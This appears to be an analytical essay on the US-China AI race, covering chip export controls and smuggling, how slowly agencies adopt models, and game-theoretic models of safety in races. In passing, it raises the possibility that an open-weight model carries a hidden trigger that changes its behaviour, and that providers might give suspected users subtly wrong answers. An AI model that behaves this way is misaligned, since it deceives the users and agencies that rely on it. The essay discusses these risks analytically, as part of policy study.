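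In November 2026, attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, but returned within weeks. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The same few officials must divide their attention between chip controls and trade talks.

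Under a rule that took effect on November 19, exporters of advanced chips need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a license. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the buyer is American. The rule also formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

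Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 but is no longer shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where chips ended up, and gives China about 10 percent since 2022 and the United States 72 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and arrives at about an eighth.

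Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records provide some of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

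In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly a million chips. They also found that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that difference arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. Some of the servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

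### Whether the controls hold the lead

Supporters of the controls point to how little China can make for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei by 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent.

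On this view, the danger is that Washington will let China buy chips it can't make itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were much smaller. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in the third quarter would have bought about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

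Critics reply that the controls give Huawei customers it could never have won from Nvidia. Those customers fund the development of better chips and write software for them, which weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* discusses the risk that American companies will lose their share of foreign markets. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are starting to train them, as well as a shift toward models that need less computing power. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

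The controls have probably sped up China's switch to domestic chips, but China set out to make its own long before 2022. In 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 even after Washington had allowed the sale. Even so, China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and the restrictions on chipmaking machines keep Huawei from expanding fast enough to meet its new customers' demand.

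Efficiency gains are the better argument against expecting too much from the controls. Suppose new methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by 90% each year, and both countries learn them. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power, roughly China's position, would reach each ability about ten months after the leader. Even a 50-fold disadvantage would delay it by only 20 months. This is only a rough guide, because labs don't put all their chips into one model, but it suggests why a large difference in chips produces a modest lag in models.

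The follower would still be limited to running far fewer copies of each model than the leader. The controls therefore do more to limit how much AI work Chinese agencies can do than to keep any particular ability from them. Limiting quantity helps little if one good model, run for a week, can find a flaw that gives access to a ministry's network.

### What secrecy costs

Feith observes that researchers at American AI companies travel, publish, change jobs and work with contractors. This openness gives spies many ways in, but he acknowledges that it also helps innovation. The wartime atomic bomb project shows both effects. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman led a group of young technicians who did calculations without knowing their purpose. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months,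 though they had also found a way to work on several problems at once.

A state that keeps secrets from its allies can also lose their help. British scientists worked on the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, and Britain spent the next six years building its own bomb. The ban was better justified than Congress knew, because Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of the most valuable secrets from Los Alamos, had come with the British team. Anthropic's limits on Mythos had a similar drawback, since most allied companies and ministries couldn't use the model to repair their own software.

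Whether a leader benefits from secrecy depends on how much of its rival's progress comes from copying. Tighter security might, for example, add three months to the rival's lag but slow the leader's own research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months a year. If the rival advances mostly through its own work, the leader would lose those three months again after two and a half years. If the rival relies mainly on the leader's results, it would slow down too, and the gain can last. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI is therefore also an argument for secrecy, but American companies can't observe how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

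This calculation favors guarding weights over guarding research. Few researchers need to copy an entire model to do their work, so a lab can restrict access to the weights without stopping its staff from talking to one another. Keeping methods secret interferes with research much more. The four months between o1 and R1 also suggest that secrecy may not protect methods for long.

### States without a frontier model of their own

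Most governments have no frontier model and use one made abroad. A ministry that uses an American model over the internet can lose it overnight. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two strongest models for everyone. The ministry also has to show its questions to a foreign company, which few intelligence services would accept for secret material. If American companies follow the September advice on distillation, a ministry under suspicion could also receive subtly wrong answers without knowing it.

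An open-weight model solves these problems. An agency can run it on its own machines without an internet connection and train it further on secret files, and nobody can withdraw it. According to Axios, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on one index and cost about a fifth as much to run. But the agency has to trust the developer, because tests can't rule out that a model has learned to behave differently when it sees a particular word or name. The agency also needs chips, and the November rule gives Washington some control over those in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, whichever model they run.

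Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, offers another option. Its Fugu Ultra system passes work among publicly available models, choosing whichever suit the task. Sakana says the system can match Mythos and advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but the claim about export controls goes too far. If each of three models has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. But if all three are American, one order from Washington could remove them together, and the chance might be close to 10 percent. The system protects users from the loss of any one supplier, but it protects them from a US order only as far as models from other countries are good enough. It also sends a ministry's questions to several foreign companies instead of one.

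Some countries are trying to build their own AI models. Domyn, an Italian company, has announced an open model called Europa that will support all 24 official languages of the European Union. Domyn worked with Nvidia on its supercomputer, so even this project depends on an American supplier.

Most of the open models that governments can download today come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. A government would keep the copies it had, but they would soon be outdated. If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold within a year.

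## Why the best models do not at once make the strongest agencies

A country's companies can have the world's best AI models while its intelligence agencies are still unable to use them. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Fourteen months later, in May 2024, Microsoft finally had a version running on a network with no internet connection, where American agencies could use it on secret material. Bloomberg reported that the agencies still had to test and approve it. Delays like this are a large part of the adoption gap.

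### From a released model to secret work

An agency first has to buy the model. Under ordinary American rules a large purchase can take years, because officials write detailed requirements, hold a competition and sometimes face a legal protest from a losing bidder. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries, now uses a type of contract that avoids most of these rules. It completed its latest such purchase in 40 days, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of a conference of current and former intelligence officials.

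The system then needs security approval. Engineers document where the data goes, who can reach it and how they would notice a break-in, and an official signs an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk. Speakers at the conference said that slow approvals often stifle startups before they can deploy anything. Large companies wait too. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that in June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI site, in early July. It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

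Secret material requires separate computers. A company has to install its model on machines inside a guarded building, find staff with security clearances to run them, and carry in every update. For troops in the field, an enemy will also try to cut their connection to any data center. OpenAI's Pentagon contract covers only cloud access, according to The Cipher Brief. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, partly to build AI that works without good communications, but the project is at an early stage.

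A newly installed model contains no information from an agency's files, which are usually spread across many databases, some open only to people who need them for a particular job. If the model could read everything, its answer to a question about a submarine from an analyst who studies China's navy might reveal a secret source whom the analyst is not allowed to know about. The software therefore has to check the analyst's permissions for each document before the model reads it, which works only if those permissions are recorded correctly.

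The more reliable a model has to be, the longer it takes to test. To be 95 percent sure that a model makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of tasks, testers need to see it complete about 300 typical tasks without a serious mistake. To be as sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 tasks. If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each answer, 3,000 answers take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A new version of the model may behave differently, so careful testers would have to start again.

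Staff also need training, but a little training may do harm. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes a study he did with Lauren Kahn. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much (automation bias), and people who knew more judged it better. If intelligence officers behave the same way, giving everyone at an agency a short introductory course could lead to more errors like the false report about the Chinese ship.

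Even a tool that works well saves little time if the agency keeps its old procedures. Suppose a report takes ten days, of which analysts spend two writing and eight waiting for data, comments and approval. A model that writes the draft in minutes shortens the process by at most 20 percent. To save more, managers have to decide which approvals to drop, and some would have to drop their own. Similarly, factories gained little from electricity when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

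Purchasing is probably no longer the slowest step for agencies that can use the faster contracts. Attendees at the same conference heard that experts who work directly with military commands have deployed ChatDIA, an internal chatbot, in as little as three months. Replacing a model that people already rely on can take longer. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic early in 2026, officials fast-tracked the move of classified work to other companies' models, but in September they still expected the move to take until October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

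### What practitioners think is holding them back

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The researchers invited 350 people and collected answers between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of that group, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department and 21 percent in an intelligence agency. The survey had more than 70 questions about the risks and benefits of AI, how soon it will advance, its use in war, and policy.

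Seventy-eight percent of respondents named cybersecurity and defense among the areas where AI could help national security most, and 73 percent named intelligence analysis and early warning. Fifty-nine percent named the speed of response among the biggest gaps in America's defenses against AI threats, 48 percent named laws and regulations, and 38 percent named coordination with companies. The most common military worry, which 62 percent placed among their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Ninety-six percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in all fields by 2032. Thirty-eight percent wanted to balance speed and safety in developing AI, while 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed.

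The 59 percent figure is about responding to attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about adoption. The explanations for slow adoption come from optional written answers. Respondents wrote most often about people, saying the government has too few who understand what AI can and can't do. Many blamed data that sits in separate systems and can't be combined, and about a quarter of those who wrote about constraints blamed slow purchasing. Some thought their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said leaders overestimate today's models and underestimate how hard it is to connect them to military equipment.

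The exact percentages deserve little weight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional contacts, and acknowledge that people interested in AI's risks may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The complaints about data are more convincing because they match known cases, such as the correction that had not reached the target database before the strike on the school in Minab.

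Respondents wanted faster purchasing but also complained that the government can't test models independently and must rely on what companies tell it. More testing would slow each purchase unless the government had testers and realistic secret test material ready before a new model arrived. CAISI's benchmarks can't replace that material because they don't show whether a model reads an agency's own files correctly.

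### Two theories of who adopts first

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. He applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). His main cautionary example is Britain's Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed war at sea.

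Horowitz expected money to be a small obstacle if civilian companies led the development of AI, because rivals can copy software and buy commercial products. Being first would then give a state only a short advantage, and the military gap between the United States and China could narrow. He thought the opposite could happen if the most important military uses needed secret research or more computing power than most states could afford.

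How much a military must reorganize to adopt AI depends on how it uses the technology. Project Maven was relatively easy to adopt, Horowitz argued, because software that analyzes drone video doesn't threaten the status of senior officers. Swarms of cheap drones could threaten the fighter pilots who run the Air Force. On this theory, the United States could invent the best AI and still lose its advantage if it used the technology only to improve what its military already does. China can copy the technology but has to reorganize too, which can be slow. By 2018 its navy had worked on carriers for two decades and was only beginning to operate them well.

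Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that inventing a technology first matters less than using it, but he is more doubtful that rivals will catch up. In an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he said that past industrial leaders were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which required broad education and training. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* extended this argument to armed forces. A military can't develop hundreds of uses for electricity or AI by itself, so it depends on civilian engineers and companies.

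Ding and Dafoe tested the idea on Russia and Britain before and during the First World War. Russia was advanced in some military uses of electricity. It jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, and Japan had earlier sent a delegation to learn from Russia's school for naval mines. But Russia had few electrical engineers or companies outside the military, and its forces electrified much more slowly than Britain's. To check whether Russia was simply poorer or worse organized, Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which need only a small group of specialists. Russia came closer to keeping up in submarines, and it launched the first one that could lay mines.

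This is a clever comparison, but it is only one case, as they acknowledge. If it holds for AI, America's large AI industry should help its armed forces stay ahead, provided the two can work together. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that China's military has weak ties to its civilian technology companies, but the book they rely on is from 2013. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that Ding also considers China much worse at spreading technology than most people think. Chan, however, expects China to adopt robots faster than the United States, which suggests the opposite, at least for factories. The United States is also not an obvious leader in everyday use of AI. According to The Cipher Brief, Stanford's AI Index ranked it 24th in the world, with 28 percent adoption compared with 61 percent in Singapore.

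Ding and Dafoe think most people expect AI to change militaries sooner than it will. If AI takes as long as electricity did, its full effects might not arrive until the 2050s. AI seems likely to take less time, because it can run on networks that armies already have, while electricity required new power stations, wires and motors. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that newer technologies have produced benefits sooner.

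### What is known about China

The Pentagon didn't need a new law to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and China's military has trouble adopting AI too. The Cipher Brief therefore oversimplifies when it suggests that China can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first.

China's policy of civil-military fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, is meant to let the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities. Procurement records suggest it has partly succeeded. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but newer private companies and universities also won contracts. Such records show who received an order, but rarely whether soldiers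 use the product.

Open-weight models make the first steps easier, because a unit can install one without negotiating with its developer. The Chinese military is using DeepSeek's models in its effort to modernize its health care, according to an American think tank cited by The Cipher Brief. Horowitz's theory would predict an early start in hospitals, where AI doesn't threaten any commander's position.

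Chinese officers and researchers make many of the same complaints as Americans. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war and found concerns about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders couldn't trust. China's military press has for years criticized the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Horowitz noted that autocracies may like AI because it reduces their reliance on people they distrust. But officers who can't judge a situation will also find it hard to tell when a program's assessment of it is wrong.

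These complaints don't show which country is ahead. Writers in both countries may emphasize problems to win money or reforms, and an army that openly discusses its weaknesses may be fixing them. China's lack of combat data is a more definite disadvantage, because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979. It may be getting some of this data from Russia. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by three news organizations, which described a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology.

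China's leaders have shown that they are willing and able to reorganize their military quickly. At the end of 2015 they created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. They broke it up in 2024, which suggests that it hadn't worked as they had hoped. Corruption investigations have brought down two defense ministers, one of whom used to run weapons purchasing. These investigations give officers good reason to delay signing contracts they might have to justify to investigators.

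China's police and Ministry of State Security probably find it easier to adopt AI than its army does. Their cameras and phone records produce new data every day, and officers often learn within hours whether a program identified the right person. An army at peace rarely gets such feedback. China may well be far ahead in using AI to catch spies but far behind in using it to command a battle.

### Whether a lead of months matters

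America's lead in AI models can survive long delays in military adoption if China's delays are just as long. The lead in use equals the lead in models plus China's delay in adopting a model, minus America's delay. If America leads by six months and both countries take two years, American forces still use models that are six months better. At the recent growth rate in the length of tasks that models can complete, those models could handle tasks about three times as long as the ones China's forces use. The Cipher Brief calls America's lead of a few months effectively meaningless for the military because armed forces need years to absorb AI, but those years reduce the lead only if America takes longer than China.

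A difference in adoption delays can easily matter more than the lead in models. If American models were six months ahead, but the United States took 24 months to adopt them and China took 15, Chinese forces would be three months ahead in practice. Nobody outside the two governments has good enough figures to make this calculation for real agencies. Still, the example suggests that the lead in models becomes more important as adoption speeds up, because when both sides need only a few weeks, their delays can't differ by much.

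Adoption has sped up for AI that companies sell as a ready-made service. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than 2 million in a single week by September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The F-35 fighter, by comparison, took nearly 14 years to go from the main development contract to the first combat-ready squadron. Once people use a service like GenAI.mil, the Pentagon can replace the model behind it without retraining everyone.

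Many GenAI.mil users may do little with it. The power users counted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) make up about a quarter of the weekly total. The site is also for unclassified work, and helping someone write a memo is much easier than changing how a headquarters plans an attack. Ding and Dafoe argue similarly that buying one generator shouldn't count as adopting electricity. In The Cipher Brief, the former defense and intelligence official Aaron Estes warns that commercial tools are built for office productivity, while military AI has to handle missing data and enemies who try to deceive it.

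The argument that armies are slow to adopt new models applies least to hacking, because a few dozen specialists can use a model without waiting for the rest of the armed forces to change. The NSA reportedly had early access to Mythos. If a state had a six-month lead in AI, a small team could use that time to find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks, while an army might spend it testing whether the model was safe to use for choosing targets.

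## How the size of a gap changes the risks that rivals take

A state that leads in AI can use some of its lead to test a system before relying on it. Whether it does depends on how close its rival is and how much it fears losing. Many game theorists who study this choice build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

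### How a lead pays for safety

Each side in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a side down, so its score is its capability minus s. The side with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each side values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A side with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

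Suppose two sides both know that the leader's capability is higher by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower will therefore undercut the leader whenever s − D is more than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is more than D/e. The leader wants to prevent this, and the highest safety level it can choose without being undercut is D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

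With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. If the lead and the enmity are both 0.5, the risk is zero.

These units are easier to understand as time. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a side's score, so if that would save a developer ten months, a two-month lead is a D of 0.2. An American lead of four to six months over China would then be a D of 0.4 to 0.6, enough for complete safety only if enmity were no higher than D. Nobody knows how many months dropping every precaution would save, but if it were two years, the same lead would provide much less safety.

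### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
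| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability and a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to be careful. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

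Better information also raises the risk in this example, which is awkward for intelligence agencies, since their job is to find out what rivals can do. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. The safest case is the one in which developers don't know even their own capability. That was a fair description of AI research in 2013, but it no longer is.

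Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the finding about information by adding luck. In their model, a higher score raises a side's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. A side that is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A side that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

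When m is very large, Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same D/e formula, and knowing a rival's capability can be more dangerous than knowing only one's own. The order reverses when m is lower, and in their main example this happens at an m of 6. Cutting corners then improves the odds less, and rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. Good intelligence about a rival's AI is therefore most dangerous when the race is close and both sides believe a small lead will decide it.

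Their best historical case for the idea that certainty encourages risk is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could work. The United States spent heavily on building one and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still had a slight fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea, though by then the United States was also at war.

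The missile gap fits the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues less well. They point out that Soviet boasting led the United States to build more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, but their model is about cutting corners on safety, which is different from building many missiles.

In both models each side chooses its safety level only once. Information can help more when rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or holding back can last, and if it is high, endless racing is not stable. Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that cheats can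 build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if its rival has stopped, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can enforce it. Yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In the stag hunt, another game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, so they can cooperate without enforcement if they trust each other.

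*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two equal countries can each develop AI at a normal pace or race. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, but a country that holds back while its rival races has a smaller chance, x. If either one races, both suffer an expected loss, c, from the added danger. When its rival holds back, a country that races gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

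Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30 percent. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table gives one country's expected result for two levels of shared cost.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race | 5.0 | 3.0 |

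If the harm is 1, racing is always better. If it is 3, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than 53 percent, which is 1.6 divided by the harm. If the harm is 10, a chance above 16 percent is enough.

The dispute over which game describes AI is therefore mostly about the size of these numbers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to bring a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once building the AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is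 only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be 50 percent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that pauses alone loses security relative to its rival. But its formula for security includes only the two states' capabilities. The formula favors racing because it omits the harm from a disaster, which could make restraint worthwhile. It may still be a good description of how some officials think, since losing to a rival feels more immediate than an accident that has never happened.

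Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still be cautious if they face it repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that repeatedly choose their pace and punish a single breach by racing from then on. If the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon, and both earn more from ordinary AI while they hold back, the fear of losing that income can keep them cautious. This works much less well when both think the race is nearly over.

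### When one side is behind

Abraham and colleagues assume that rivals are equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add a capability gap and ask when a leader and a follower would each pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races is faster but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win.

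When the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, their formulas imply that equal rivals will each pause if the other does, provided that the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of winning. If one side leads by 0.2, it will match a rival's pause however small that harm is, but the follower will do so only if the harm is at least 3.6 times the value of winning. The leader has little to gain by taking risks because it will probably win anyway, while the follower has little chance of winning without them.

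Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Equal rivals could both pause, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or both race, which carries a 15 percent risk. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses, the follower races, and the risk is about 6 percent. With a lead of 0.5, the risk falls below 1 percent because the follower hardly ever wins. A moderate gap therefore rules out both the most dangerous outcome and the safest one. These numbers are only illustrative because Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers.

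*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also suggests that a wider gap is not always safer. In its model, two rivals can deploy a new technology early or wait until they understand it better. The follower usually waits if it is far behind or if the two are only moderately hostile. But if they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it is willing to risk deploying early, and the danger falls if it catches up. Chip controls could therefore add to the danger if they keep China slightly behind, but might not if they put it far behind.

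A little evidence also comes from an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other over at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback after winning. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful when it was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

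When an opponent chose unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round rose by roughly 80 to 90 percent. Despite the paper's title, the effect of falling behind was less certain, barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these tests in advance, and the 338 participants risked their own winnings rather than a shared disaster. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that falling behind makes them desperate.

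### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that a government requirement for everyone in a race to take precautions helps only within a certain range of risk. In their model, careless developers work faster than careful ones, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. At that speed, when a large prize is close, two careless developers do better on average than two careful ones if the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, because 1.5 times their chance of avoiding one is then more than 1. Below that threshold, requiring caution would only delay a useful technology.

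When the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, developers would be better off if all of them were careful, but carelessness can still spread. Two careful developers split the prize, while a careless one takes all of it from a careful one. A developer equally likely to meet either type of rival wins three times as much of the prize by being careless, and wins it 1.5 times as fast. Together these make a 4.5-fold advantage, so carelessness is the worse choice only when the chance of avoiding a setback is less than 1 in 4.5, which means a risk above 78 percent. Regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, but above that developers are careful without it.

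Han and colleagues count only what happens to the developers. If a setback also hurt people outside the race, regulation would start to help at a risk below 33 percent. For AI that could harm whole countries, that threshold might be close to zero.

How much a rule reduces risk also depends on what it requires. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from a scenario in which three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three accepted a common speed limit on research, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without a speed limit, would reduce the risk only to 54 percent, since each lab would still gain by going faster. If one lab slowed down alone,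 the others would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost. A strict American rule that didn't bind Chinese labs would have a similar weakness.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single winner, and whether there is a disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Both sides then took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own caution but controlled only part of the danger. If China can build the same system six months after the United States, American caution protects the world only for those six months.

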